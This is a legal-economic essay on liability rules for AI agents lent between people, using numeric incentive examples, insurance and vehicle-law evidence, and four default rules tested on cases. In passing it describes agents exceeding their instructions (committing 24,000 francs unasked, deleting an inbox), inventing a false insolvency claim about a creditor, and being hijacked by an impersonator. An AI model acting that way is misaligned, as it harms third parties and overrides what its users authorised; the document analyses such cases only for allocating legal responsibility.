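The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted the "cheapest cost avoider" to pay, meaning whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he proposed simple strict liability rules of this kind to replace fault-based rules. Courts would save the expense of deciding who had been careless in each case.

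*Delegation Rights* (2026) would place responsibility for an AI agent's actions on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. An agent's provider, for example, would answer for actions outside the agent's authorisation. The paper adds that no particular liability rule follows from its economic model.

Calabresi's idea of a cheapest avoider assumes that one person can prevent the accident alone, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics. For example, if two neighbours share a gate and either can shut it, only one of them needs to. Shared agents rarely fit this assumption. Ana can restore the approval step and Ben can word his request carefully, and each precaution may prevent a mistake that the other would not.

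Splitting the damages between owner and borrower creates a different problem, which the economist Bengt Holmström analysed as moral hazard in teams. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies his theory to AI agents that can pay to check for a danger to someone else. Whoever checks pays the full cost but gets little of the benefit.

People who share an agent and split its losses can each have too little reason to take care. For example, five colleagues might share an agent and split a loss of 10,000 equally. One of them could spend 100 on a check that lowers the chance of the loss by three percentage points. The check would save the group 300 on average, but only 60 of that would go to her, so she has a financial reason to skip it.

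### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the harm of 10,000, which matches Carla's loss. Care costs the owner 250, perhaps for the time spent restoring approvals and restricting whom the agent can write to. It costs the borrower 100 to write a precise instruction and read the drafts. Expected harm, the average loss per loan over many similar loans, is the chance of harm multiplied by 10,000.

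| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Owner only | 4% | 400 | 250 | 650 |
| Borrower only | 5% | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Both | 1% | 100 | 350 | 450 |

If only one of them could take care, it should be the borrower, but it costs even less if both do. To see which rules lead both to take care, assume for now that both know these numbers, try to keep their own costs down, and could afford to pay 10,000.

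If the owner always pays, the borrower loses nothing when the agent causes harm, so he doesn't spend his 100 on care. The owner spends 250 to reduce her expected loss from 1,000 to 400, for a total cost of 650.

If the borrower always pays instead, the owner does not spend her 250 on care. The borrower spends 100 to reduce his expected loss from 1,000 to 500, so the total cost is 600.

An equal split does no better, though it looks fairer. The borrower takes care whatever the owner does, because care costs him 100 and saves him at least 150. When he is careful, the owner's care would reduce expected harm from 500 to 100. Her half of that saving is 200, but her care costs 250, so she doesn't take it. The total is again 600, made up of 500 in expected harm and 100 for the borrower's care.

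An unequal split could give both of them a reason to take care, but only within a narrow range. Taking care is worthwhile for the owner only if she bears at least 62.5% of the loss, and for the borrower only if he bears at least a third. A court could satisfy both conditions by charging the owner 65%, but without knowing the costs and probabilities it would need luck to choose that figure. Shavell shows that when people can vary how careful they are, instead of just being careful or careless, no fixed split gives both of them the right incentive, because each would have to face the whole loss.

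### Recovering the money from a careless borrower

Recourse can make the owner and the borrower each face the whole loss without charging for it twice. The owner compensates the victim, then recovers the full amount from the borrower if he was careless. If the owner is careful and the borrower is not, the borrower has a 4% chance of having to pay 10,000. Carelessness would save him 100 but cost him 400 on average, so he takes care.

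The owner then expects to bear any loss herself, since a careful borrower owes her nothing. She can reduce her expected loss from 500 to 100 by spending 250, so both of them take care and the total falls to 450.

The reverse rule, under which the borrower compensates the victim and recovers the full amount from a careless owner, also gives both parties a reason to take care. If the borrower is careful, an owner who skips her precautions saves 250 but risks 500. If the owner is careful, the borrower can spend 100 on precautions to reduce his expected loss from 400 to 100.

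A pure fault rule, under which the owner and borrower each pay only if they were careless, produces the same care. As Shavell explains, if one has been careful, the other faces the whole loss for being careless. But if both have been careful and the agent still causes harm, the victim gets nothing.

| Rule | Who takes care | Owner's expected cost | Borrower's expected cost | Victim's uncompensated loss | Total |
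|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner always pays | Owner | 650 | 0 | 0 | 650 |
| Borrower always pays | Borrower | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Equal split | Borrower | 250 | 350 | 0 | 600 |
| Owner pays, recovers from careless borrower | Both | 350 | 100 | 0 | 450 |
| Borrower pays, recovers from careless owner | Both | 250 | 200 | 0 | 450 |
| Each pays only if careless | Both | 250 | 100 | 100 | 450 |

Both versions of recourse produce the same care, so the choice between them depends on factors the example leaves out, such as the evidence a court needs. If the owner pays first, the court has to judge only the borrower's care, and if the borrower pays first, it has to judge only the owner's.

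A fault rule gives people little reason to take precautions that a court can't observe, but someone who must pay regardless of fault has a reason to take those too. Much of an owner's care is hard to observe, such as testing the agent, clearing out old memories and thinking about whom to lend it to. A borrower's care consists largely of what he types and whether he reads the drafts, which a log may show. This favours making the owner pay first, although one part of her care, the approval setting she chose, may be the easiest fact in the dispute to prove.

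The liability rule also affects how widely the owner lends the agent. Even when everyone is careful, each loan leaves expected harm of 100, so if Ana lends her agent to twenty careful friends, the expected harm is 2,000. If none of that falls on her, she has little reason to refuse a twenty-first friend who barely needs it. But the borrower decides how often to use the agent, and one who runs hundreds of tasks may create more risk than Ana did by lending it. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on care can get both decisions right, so the loss that remains when both are careful should fall on whoever's decisions affect the risk more.

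A business that leases out agents may also spread the cost of its care across its leases. If it spends 250 once on a configuration that 100 customers use, care costs it 2.50 per lease. It then becomes the cheapest avoider, and even an equal split of liability would make both sides careful.

The example also leaves out the provider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party who could reduce the harm will do too little to reduce it if it never has to pay. It objects that the person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the faulty memory that caused the error is not. Whoever compensates the victim could also have a claim against a careless provider, but under OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms, Ana might recover only a few hundred dollars.

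Recourse can also lead to a second dispute after the victim's claim. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive. But in the example, harm occurs in only one loan in a hundred when both people are careful. Even legal costs of 5,000 per incident would add 50 to the expected cost of a loan, while care by both saves 150 compared with the best of the simple rules.

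### What if the borrower has no money, or nobody can prove he was careless?

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe two ways liability fails to make people careful. Some people who cause harm never end up in court, and others cannot pay what they owe.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people who cannot pay a judgment in full. Someone with assets of $30,000 loses the same amount whether the judgment is $30,000 or $100,000. If Ben has only 1,000, being careless under the owner-pays-first rule gives him a 4% chance of losing it all, an expected loss of 40. Precautions would cost him 100, so he skips them. Ana must still cover the other 9,000, so she takes care, and the total rises to 650.

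Ben needs more than 2,500, not the full 10,000, to have enough reason to be careful, because 4% of 2,500 is 100, the cost of care. Shavell proves more generally that fault rules can make people take proper care even if they could not pay for all the harm, because careful people avoid liability altogether. Under the mirror-image rule, Ben pays even when he is careful, so he would need more than about 3,300 for care to be worth its cost to him.

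The mirror-image rule can fail badly if the borrower is poor. Suppose Carla can claim only from Ben, who has 1,000, and Ben can recover from Ana only what he has actually paid. Ben has too little at stake to be careful. If Ana is careless, she faces a 10% chance of reimbursing him 1,000, or 100 on average, so she won't spend 250 on care. If neither is careful, the total returns to 1,000, and Carla can collect at most a tenth of her loss. Letting Carla also sue a careless Ana directly would give Ana a reason to take care again. A similar problem arises if the owner has to pay first and has no money, so a victim needs to be able to claim from whoever can pay.

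Lack of proof weakens recourse in much the same way. A careless borrower with ample assets risks 400 if Ana can always prove his carelessness, but only 80 if she can prove it a fifth of the time. For care to be worth the 100 it costs him, she must be able to prove carelessness more than 25% of the time. Under the mirror-image rule, the owner's carelessness must be provable more than half the time, because her care costs more.

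The two weaknesses also add up. If Ben had 5,000 and Ana could prove his carelessness half the time, carelessness would save him about as much as he could expect to lose from it.

When carelessness is hard to prove, higher damages for those who are caught can help, but only if they can pay. If courts identify one wrongdoer in five, that person owes five times the harm under Shavell's formula, or 50,000 here. A little over 12,500 would be enough to make this borrower careful, but the borrower has only 1,000.

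### Insurance and deposits

Compulsory insurance would help victims get paid, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can tell careful borrowers from careless ones. Suppose every borrower must insure fully against claims from owners. If the insurer can tell them apart, a fair premium is 400 for a careless borrower and nothing for a careful one, so Ben would spend 100 on care to avoid the premium. If it can't, he pays the same premium either way and has no financial reason to be careful.

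Compulsory insurance can be worse than no insurance if its price ignores how the insured person behaves. With assets of 3,000 and no policy, Ben would risk 120 by being careless, so he would take care. A compulsory policy with such a price would remove that reason. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they can't.

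Insurers can check safety equipment more easily than everyday behaviour. They can inspect an agent's approval setting once and require the owner to keep it on, much as they do with a sprinkler system. How a borrower words each instruction is harder to check. Insurance therefore seems likely to improve owners' care more than borrowers'.

Even owners may be hard to insure at a sensible price. The actuary Li says in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave little record of their actions and do not always behave the same way. When an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta, it was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

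Liability insurance may also reduce people's care more than insurance on their own property does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that people still want to avoid accidents that hurt themselves, even if an insurer will pay. Apart from conscience and reputation, Ana and Ben have no comparable reason to worry about Carla's contract.

There is some evidence of this effect among drivers. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* used data from all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. It found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths, and that laws reducing drivers' liability for accidents raised deaths by about 6%. Many drivers apparently took less care when they would bear less of the cost of an accident, even though they were also risking their own lives.

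Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and premiums tied to safety standards. They are concerned with much larger dangers than a loan between friends, including attacks by terrorists who could never pay for the harm they caused. When Ana and Ben are both careful, the expected harm from their loan is 100, and the paperwork for an insurance policy could easily cost more than that.

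*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a model in which whoever deploys an agent posts a bond and loses money from it if the agent causes verified harm. The deployer's liability is capped at the bond if the agent stayed within its authorised limits, and unlimited if it didn't. This encourages people to keep agents within their limits, but a victim whose loss exceeds the bond may need another source of compensation.

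Requiring a deposit doesn't increase the total amount a poor borrower can lose. If Ben hands over his last 1,000 and forfeits it only when the agent causes harm, carelessness still adds just 40 to his expected loss. He has a much stronger incentive if he forfeits the deposit whenever he skips the required checks, even if no one is hurt. Taking care is then worthwhile for him as long as Ana would catch him more than one time in ten. A penalty for carelessness itself can be much smaller than the harm it prevents, because it applies whether or not that unlikely harm occurs.

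A rule that only people with at least 10,000 may borrow an agent would also ensure that borrowers could pay. But as Shavell points out, such rules exclude people who could afford the expected harm and might have taken reasonable care. In this example, someone with 3,000 has enough at stake to be careful. Requiring the borrower to approve each draft before the software sends it would exclude nobody, though he might still approve a draft without reading it properly.

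### Would owners stop lending, or stop looking?

A liability rule can prevent harm by making people careful or by making them give up the activity. Giving it up is wasteful if the activity was worth its risks. Suppose borrowing the agent is worth 700 to Ben, and the loan's total expected cost is 450 if both he and Ana are careful. The loan is worthwhile overall, but if Ana pays first, she bears 350 of that cost and gets only his gratitude in return, so she may well refuse to lend it.

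Ben could pay her 400 and both would be better off, but the loan would then be a lease, which her provider may forbid. If he was already short of money, paying her would also leave him with less to lose.

Changing who pays first would help less than Ana might expect, because under the mirror-image rule she still bears 250, the cost of her own precautions. If the borrower always paid, she would bear nothing and would probably lend, but she would take no care. The loan would then produce a net benefit of 100, compared with 250 if both were careful and nothing if she refused to lend. For small favours between friends, a rule that makes owners very careful could therefore do more harm than good if it also stops many of them from lending.

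Commercial lessors can add the expected cost of liability to their price, and customers who value the agent enough will pay it. If customers won't pay that price, the lease probably wasn't worth the risk. The argument that liability discourages lending is therefore stronger for Ana than for a company on Amazon's marketplace.

Negligent entrustment might also lead owners to avoid monitoring borrowers. An owner who reads a borrower's requests may learn something that makes it careless to continue the loan. If she never reads them, she can say she didn't know. Courts can ask what she should have known, but that is harder to prove than what she did know.

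If the owner must pay first regardless of what she knew, she gains nothing by staying ignorant. She has a reason to check on the agent, because she might stop the harm, and to keep records, because they could show that the borrower was careless. Under the opposite rule, she pays only if someone proves that she was careless, so missing records may protect her. This is another argument for making the owner pay first, though it rests on reasoning about incentives, not on observations of agents' owners.

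### Evidence from cars, taxis and bars

No controlled study seems to have tested whether making owners liable for lent or rented vehicles reduces accidents, or how the Graves Amendment, which ended that liability for rental companies, affected safety. Most of the figures come from people with a financial interest in the answer.

Car makers and dealers argued that New York's old rule discouraged leasing. Work Truck's *Automakers, Dealers Push to Revoke N.Y.’s Vicarious Liability Law* (2004) reported that 19 car makers had stopped leasing vehicles in the state. Leasing of new cars and light trucks had fallen by 36%, twice the national average, which suggests that around half of the fall might have happened anyway. Several of these car makers offered loans instead. Monthly payments tended to be higher than on a lease, but some customers may still have got a car that way.

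In *NHTSA Oversight*, James (2010) testified to the US Senate for truck rental companies and their allies, arguing that companies cannot control how customers drive. James described a small rental firm in Albany whose customer had promised to be the only driver but lent the car to her son, who hit a pedestrian in New York City. The firm's owner, Sharon Faulkner, sold the business after the pedestrian sued. She wrote that more than 300 rental companies had closed in New York while the liability rule was in force. But the rule had been in force for some eighty years, and we cannot tell from the figure how many would have closed without it.

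Leesfield, in *NHTSA Oversight*, told the same subcommittee that the Graves Amendment had removed rental companies' reason to check their customers. Leesfield said the companies verified the credit card but not the driving record, and that taxpayers paid for victims' medical care. A critic quoted in Insurance Journal's *Federal Law Drives Away Vicarious Liability for Auto Rental Firms* (2005) objected that the law moved losses from insured companies to drivers who could rarely pay for a lifetime of care. These complaints about compensation are plausible, but neither source compares accident rates before and after the change.

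Better studies exist on related questions. Schneider (2010), in *Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts*, compared all New York City taxi drivers who leased their cabs long-term with those who owned them. Careless drivers might be more likely to lease, so Schneider also followed drivers who switched from leasing to owning. Schneider attributed a sizeable fraction of the lessees' accidents, driving violations and failed inspections to the incentives that leasing created. This supports the assumption that people take less care of something when another person bears part of the cost, but it doesn't show what would happen if owners had to compensate victims.

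*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) examines American reforms of the rule that lets a victim collect full damages from any one of several responsible parties. Accidental deaths fell when states reformed the rule. Carvell and colleagues think this may be because people took more care once they could no longer count on someone else to pay. In their theory, the effect depends on whether anyone can observe that care and on how the parties' actions combine to cause harm. The finding suggests a risk in making Ana pay for everything without an effective way to recover money from Ben.

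Evidence from bars, by contrast, supports holding the supplier liable. Many American states have "dram shop" laws, which can make a seller of alcohol pay for harm that a drunk customer causes. The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption* includes a study of the contiguous states from 1982 to 1988 that associated these laws with a 2.5% lower death rate among drivers at night. A bartender can refuse to serve a visibly drunk customer, but an agent's owner may never see the instruction that causes the harm. Liability could therefore have a weaker effect on her unless she can set limits in advance.

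## Which default presumptions would work for shared AI agents?

A rule creates better incentives if one person pays the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was careless. Choosing that person gets harder when a borrower has changed the agent's settings, or when an old instruction takes effect after he has returned the agent. Several scholars have proposed liability rules for AI agents, but most had in mind a single user and the company behind the software, so applying their proposals to Ana and Ben takes some guesswork.

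### What scholars have proposed

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) suggests treating an agent's user as its keeper, on the model of the UK's Animals Act 1971. Under that Act, keepers are strictly liable for harm done by an animal of a dangerous species and, broadly, by a dog they know to be dangerous. A user would likewise be strictly liable for harm done by an agent they knew to be dangerous, perhaps because it lacked safeguards.

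Krook wants to close a gap in criminal law and considers five scenarios, most about an agent that commits or organises a crime. For each, Krook asks whether the user, the developer, the agent and any people it hired would be liable. The only clear yes among the twenty answers is for a user who intended the crime.

Krook also raises the main objection to the proposal, which is that an agent may misbehave for the first time without warning, and a user who had no reason to think it dangerous would owe nothing. Carla's case looks like this. The proposal also leaves out the part of the Animals Act that would help most with a loan. The Act treats anyone who owns an animal or has it in his possession as a keeper, so if Ana lent Ben her dog, both would be keepers. Krook's version covers only the user.

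In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes sorting harms by who chose the means. If the user directed every step, the agent was a tool, and the ordinary law on defective products applies. If the user set a goal and the agent chose how to reach it, the user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor, and is generally not liable for methods he neither controlled nor knowingly approved. If the agent abandoned the user's goal, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

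In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao argues that a request for meetings did not authorise this, and that whoever built or supplied the agent may be liable for letting it make such a commitment without asking. This approach is attractive because courts already ask who controlled a contractor's methods, and an agent's log can show the step at which it went beyond its instructions.

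Any test based on control rewards people for not exercising it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes an earlier warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. This avoids the problem but could make a wealthy owner pay more than a poor one who behaved the same way.

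Yao's partial answer is that a user who knowingly puts an agent into autonomous mode may bear some of the blame. This does not excuse a developer whose agent then invents defamatory claims about a stranger, unless the system gave specific warnings or checked again before sending them. In Carla's case, Yao's approach would probably make the provider pay a large share and whoever switched off approvals a smaller one. But Yao assumes that the person who relaxed the controls also gave the task, and in this case Ana did one and Ben did the other.

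Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts draw a graph of everyone involved, including the AI agents, with arrows showing how each affected the next. Courts would give each arrow a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, based on how far the action steered the agent towards a harmful goal, how foreseeable the harm was, and whether the action fell short of reasonable safety. An ordinary causal diagram can show that an agent contributed to the harm, and this graph is meant to also show which human choices made the agent behave that way.

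A graph of Carla's case would have arrows to the agent from the provider, Ana and Ben. Ana's would probably be heavier than Ben's, because she removed a safeguard and he made an ordinary request. However, the weights are matters of judgment, so two judges could agree on every arrow and still divide the damages differently. The graph also only organises evidence, so if the evidence is missing or the weights are equal, a court still needs a default rule to decide who pays Carla.

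Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people behind the system. They list five factors for deciding when to do so:

- how much the system acted on its own initiative;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
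- how risky the setting was.

A default presumption is meant to stop everyone involved from blaming the system's autonomy. Gervais and Nay reject making AI a legal person, and they note that the law has long held owners and keepers responsible for animals without treating the animals as persons. They add that AI systems differ from animals because people choose the systems' objectives and design.

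Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the five factors are not yet a recognised legal test. A bigger difficulty for a shared agent is that the factors help a court decide whether to hold people responsible, but not how to divide the responsibility between them. Gervais and Nay say that developers shape a system's behaviour, deployers choose its safeguards and who may use it, and users decide how far to rely on it. Gervais and Nay would distribute responsibility "accordingly", but they don't say how much each should bear. Ana fits their description of a deployer quite well.

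For agents that split up a task and pass the parts to other companies' agents, Srinivasan offers lawmakers three options: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. A victim can rarely prove which agent in the chain caused the harm, and the presumption would give her someone to sue. But the developer may not have chosen the other agents or even know which ones took part. It is also unclear whether the "developer" of Ana's agent would be the company behind the service or Ana, who set up the agent on it.

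In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) starts from Promise Theory, in which each independent part of a system can make promises only for itself. Burgess concludes that an agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for it and that the end user has "final responsibility" for choosing to use the service. These conclusions support two different defaults, and Burgess does not rank them. The underlying principle, that whoever accepts a service is responsible for that choice, applies better to Ben than to Carla, who accepted nothing.

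None of these proposals has a rule for lending. Krook comes closest, with a scenario in which several users direct one agent and each is liable for the part of a crime they knew about or could foresee. Yao divides responsibility between users and developers, and Mukherjee and Chang also include the companies that adapt and deploy a model.

### Four possible defaults

The four rules compared here draw on these proposals and on the law of vehicles and hired workers. No legislature has adopted them for shared agents and no court has tested them, so all claims about their effects are inferences.

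The default presumptions apply when a shared agent does something that would entitle the victim to compensation if a human assistant had done it. The victim therefore does not have to prove that the owner or user was careless. The presumptions cover only claims against the owner and user, and do not affect any claim against the provider.

- Owner rule: whoever had administrative control of the agent when it acted pays the victim and bears the cost.
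- User rule: whoever gave the instruction that started the task pays the victim and bears the cost.
- Joint rule: the owner and that user are jointly and severally liable to the victim. They then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if neither was at fault.
- Layered rule: the owner pays the victim unless she identifies a user who had real control, in which case he pays instead. Whoever pays can recover the money from the person responsible for the layer that failed.

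Under the layered rule, a user has real control if he specifically ordered the harmful act or had the practical power to stop it, for instance because the agent showed him its drafts or let him change its approval settings. The owner must prove that control and supply the user's name and address.

A layer has failed if a defect or a careless choice in it helped cause the harm. The provider is responsible for the model, and the user is responsible for the task they gave. Whoever last changed a standing instruction, tool or approval setting is responsible for that part of the configuration, and whoever added an entry to the agent's memory is responsible for that entry. If several layers failed, those responsible share the cost according to fault. If nobody can show which layer failed, the loss stays with whoever paid the victim.

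### How the rules would settle Carla's claim

Suppose that Ben had permission only to chat with the agent, and that the law compensates losses like Carla's, which much current law does not.

Under the owner rule, Ana pays Carla 10,000 and bears the cost. This is easy to defend here because Ana switched off the approval step, but she would also bear the cost if she had left it on and Ben had worded his request very badly.

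Under the user rule, Ben pays 10,000 for emails he neither wrote nor saw. Ana removed the check that might have caught them, yet she pays nothing. If Ben has only 1,000, Carla loses the other 9,000.

The joint rule lets Carla claim the full sum from Ana or Ben, whichever has money. A court would then compare what the two did. Ben made an ordinary request and Ana removed a safeguard, so she would probably bear most of the loss, perhaps all of it. If the court thought neither was at fault, each would pay 5,000, just as the two employers in the flooded factory case shared their loss equally.

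Under the layered rule, Ana can identify Ben but can't show that he had real control, because he couldn't see the drafts or restore the approval step. So she pays Carla. She has no claim against Ben, because his instruction was reasonable. The model invented the insolvency, so she has a good argument that the provider should share the cost, but the cap in its terms would leave her paying nearly all of it.

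Three of the four rules therefore leave Ana with most of the bill. If Ben had told the agent to warn everyone who dealt with his debtors, the layered rule would make him pay Carla instead, because he would have specifically ordered the messages. The owner rule would still make Ana pay.

Carla also needs to know whom to sue. If four friends had used the agent through one login and all denied giving the instruction, she could claim from Ana under every rule except the user rule, which would leave her with nothing.

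### Six harder cases

In each of these cases, the agent sends Carla's clients the same false message and she loses 10,000.

- Paid lease: Ana's company leases the agent to Ben's firm for a year. The contract gives the firm the settings, the list of users and the off switch, and the firm really does control them.
- Team agent: Five self-employed bookkeepers share an agent that Ana created and still administers. Dora, who can edit it, removes the approval step. Ben, who can also edit it, then asks it to collect his invoices.
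- Approvals switched off: Ana lends Ben the agent with approvals on and allows him to edit it. He turns them off to save time.
- Leftover instruction: Ben tells the agent to describe slow payers as insolvent, and it stores this in its memory. He returns the agent, and a month later Ana asks it to send some reminders of her own.
- Hijacking: While Ben has the agent, an outsider pretends to be Ana and persuades it to write to Carla's clients.
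- Hidden defect: Approvals are on, and the agent shows Ben a harmless draft. A flaw in the model makes it send a different text from the one he approved.

| Case | Owner rule | User rule | Joint rule | Layered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loan | Ana pays | Ben pays | Both owe Carla; Ana bears most | Ana pays; the provider should reimburse part |
| Paid lease | Ben's firm pays | Ben's firm pays | Ben's firm pays | Ben's firm pays; it recovers from Ana's company if the configuration it supplied failed |
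| Team agent | Ana pays | Ben pays | Ana and Ben owe Carla; Dora owes her nothing | Ben probably pays; he recovers at least part from Dora |
| Approvals switched off | Ana pays | Ben pays | Both owe Carla; Ben bears most | Ben pays; the provider should reimburse part |
| Leftover instruction | Ana pays | Ana pays | Ana pays | Ana pays; she recovers from Ben if she can prove he left the instruction |
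| Hijacking | Ana pays | The outsider owes Carla | Ana and the outsider owe Carla; the outsider should bear the cost | Ana pays unless she identifies the outsider; she recovers from whoever carelessly let him in |
| Hidden defect | Ana pays | Ben pays | Both owe Carla; each bears 5,000 | Ana pays; the provider should reimburse her |

### Where the rules disagree

The paid lease looks easy because Ben's firm has both administrative control and use of the agent. It gets harder if the contract transfers control only on paper and Ana's company still controls the settings. The company would still be the owner, and Carla could claim from it under the owner and joint rules. She could also claim under the layered rule, unless the company proved that Ben's firm had the practical power to stop the message. Only the user rule would protect the company however much control it kept. Sellers would therefore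 have good reason to lobby for that rule, and courts would have to ask who really ran the agent, as the FAA does with aircraft leases.

The four rules differ most in the case of the team agent. Ana pays under the owner rule because she administers the agent, although she neither removed the safeguard nor gave the task. Ben pays under the user rule, although Dora removed the safeguard. Only the layered rule assigns Dora any of the cost, and it can do so only if a log shows that she removed the safeguard.

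Even the layered rule may treat Ben harshly. He could have restored the approval step, but he might never have opened the settings page. A court could reasonably require Ana to prove that he knew, or should have known, that approvals were off. If she couldn't, she would have to pay Carla herself and then claim from Dora.

A shared agent can also misjudge whose instructions to follow. Yang and colleagues expect more users and longer conversations to produce more mistakes about who said what. They say an agent needs an explicit rule for choosing between users' conflicting aims. If such a mistake caused the harm, the failed layer might be the configuration, because nobody had told the agent whose orders took priority. That would suggest Ana is responsible. In an ordinary company, it would matter less to Carla which layer failed, since the employer would probably pay in every case.

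When Ben switches off approvals, the owner rule makes Ana pay the full 10,000, even though she had left them on. She chose to give him editing rights, but that charge seems excessive when he made the dangerous change. The user, joint and layered rules all put most of the cost on Ben, as long as he can pay.

The layered rule has a serious weakness if Ben can't pay. Ana can identify Ben and prove that he had real control, so Carla must claim from him. If he has only 1,000, Carla loses 9,000. Under the joint rule, she could collect the whole sum from Ana, who would then bear the risk that Ben can't pay.

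Lawmakers could reduce this problem by keeping Ana liable if Ben does not pay within, say, three months. The layered rule would then protect Carla almost as well as the joint rule. But Ana could lose 10,000 because a friend turned off a setting she had deliberately left on. Some unfairness is hard to avoid here, but Ana at least chose Ben and decided how much control to give him, while Carla chose neither of them.

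The leftover instruction shows that the wording of the user rule affects who is held responsible. Ana started the task that harmed Carla, so she counts as the user and answers for an instruction Ben gave the agent a month earlier. Extending the rule to anyone whose instruction the agent followed would include Ben, but it might also include a borrower who once asked for shorter emails.

The layered rule lets Ana recover from Ben if she can prove that he left the instruction. She might still bear part of the cost, because she could have checked the memory when she got the agent back. If the memory doesn't record who added the entry, she bears all of the cost, however careful she was in other ways. If the provider designed the memory without such a record, Ana could argue that the provider's layer failed too.

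In the hijacking case, the user rule gives Carla a claim against a criminal she will probably never find. The other three rules let her claim from Ana, though whether they should is debatable. Under German law, the keeper of a stolen car would not normally be liable, while the European Parliament's 2020 draft could have made an operator pay for what an intruder did.

The case for making Ana pay is that she chose which accounts the agent could use, so she could have limited what an intruder could do with it, while Carla could do nothing. But the outsider also deceived Ana's agent, and the provider may be better able to prevent impersonation. One compromise is to release Ana from liability if she followed the provider's security advice, which would leave Carla to claim from the provider if its identity checks were at fault.

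The case for holding either Ana or Ben liable is weakest when a hidden defect causes the harm. Neither could have done anything about the defect, yet the owner rule and the user rule would each make one of them liable, and the joint rule would split the loss between them. Kolt's test would favour holding the provider liable, because it can examine the model, change it and probably afford the damages.

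Legal experts disagree about how much liability courts will impose on AI companies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who thinks that the leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current American law to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see the technology as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove that the company was negligent.

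Vehicle law is moving in Lior's direction. According to a policy brief by the think tank interface, the law increasingly shifts responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and software developers as cars drive themselves. The layered rule would shift the final cost the same way, but Ana would still have to pay first and then prove that the model was defective. She is hardly better equipped to do that than Carla. A default rule between owners and users also cannot remove the limit in Ana's contract with the provider. Unless lawmakers restrict such limits, the layered rule gives nearly the same result as the owner rule when the model is at fault.

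### Whose oversight would each rule strengthen?

Under the owner rule, only Ana pays for mistakes, so she oversees the agent more carefully and Ben less carefully. The rule might also lead owners to stop lending their agents to friends.

The user rule has the opposite effect, although Ben can check what the agent is doing only if Ana's settings allow it. The rule also discourages record-keeping, because users who share one login can avoid liability as long as nobody can tell them apart. This is a problem for an owner who wants to know what her agent is doing, and a more serious one for victims.

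The joint rule can strengthen oversight by both the owner and the borrower if courts divide the cost according to fault. But when a court cannot tell who was at fault, it divides the cost equally, and the numerical example showed that an equal split may leave the owner with too little reason to take care. An owner with savings also has more to lose than a borrower with no money, so she has more reason to watch what both of them do.

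The layered rule gives each person a reason to look after the parts of the agent they control. It also rewards Ana for keeping good records, because she needs them to show who gave an instruction or changed a setting. It strengthens the provider's oversight only if owners can recover money from the provider in practice.

But the layered rule creates its own version of the problem Kolt describes. Ben is legally safer if he has no real control, so he might refuse to review drafts. Ana is safer if Ben has a lot of control, so she might give every borrower editing rights just so that she can blame someone else when things go wrong. Both choices would make the agent more dangerous.

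Courts could discourage this by treating Ben as having control whenever he had the chance to review drafts, even if he declined it, and by ignoring powers that Ana gave him without telling him. They could also treat careless sharing of editing rights as a failure in Ana's layer. These changes would improve the incentives but make the rule harder for two friends to understand before a loan.

### Should people be able to agree on something else?

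Under all four rules, Ana and Ben should be free to decide who bears the final cost, but not to reduce Carla's claim. The indemnity in *Transamerican* worked the same way.

This freedom would be especially useful under the owner rule. Ana could lend the agent on condition that Ben reimburse her for losses he carelessly caused, which would give him a reason to take care. Under the user rule, Ben might ask Ana to promise to cover losses from faults in her configuration. A customer who leases an agent from a large company would have little chance of negotiating such a promise, so lawmakers who chose the user rule might need to make sellers responsible for their own configurations regardless of the contract.

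The joint rule needs fewer restrictions, because Carla can claim from both people no matter what they agree between themselves. They could, for example, split the cost equally to avoid arguing about fault, or have the person with insurance pay all of it.

The layered rule should also prevent the parties from deciding by agreement who had real control, because that determines whom Carla can sue. They should still be able to agree on who pays if a layer fails. A signed handover like the one in an American aircraft lease would be useful evidence of control, but it should not protect Ana if Ben signed as the person in control and then found that he couldn't open the settings page.

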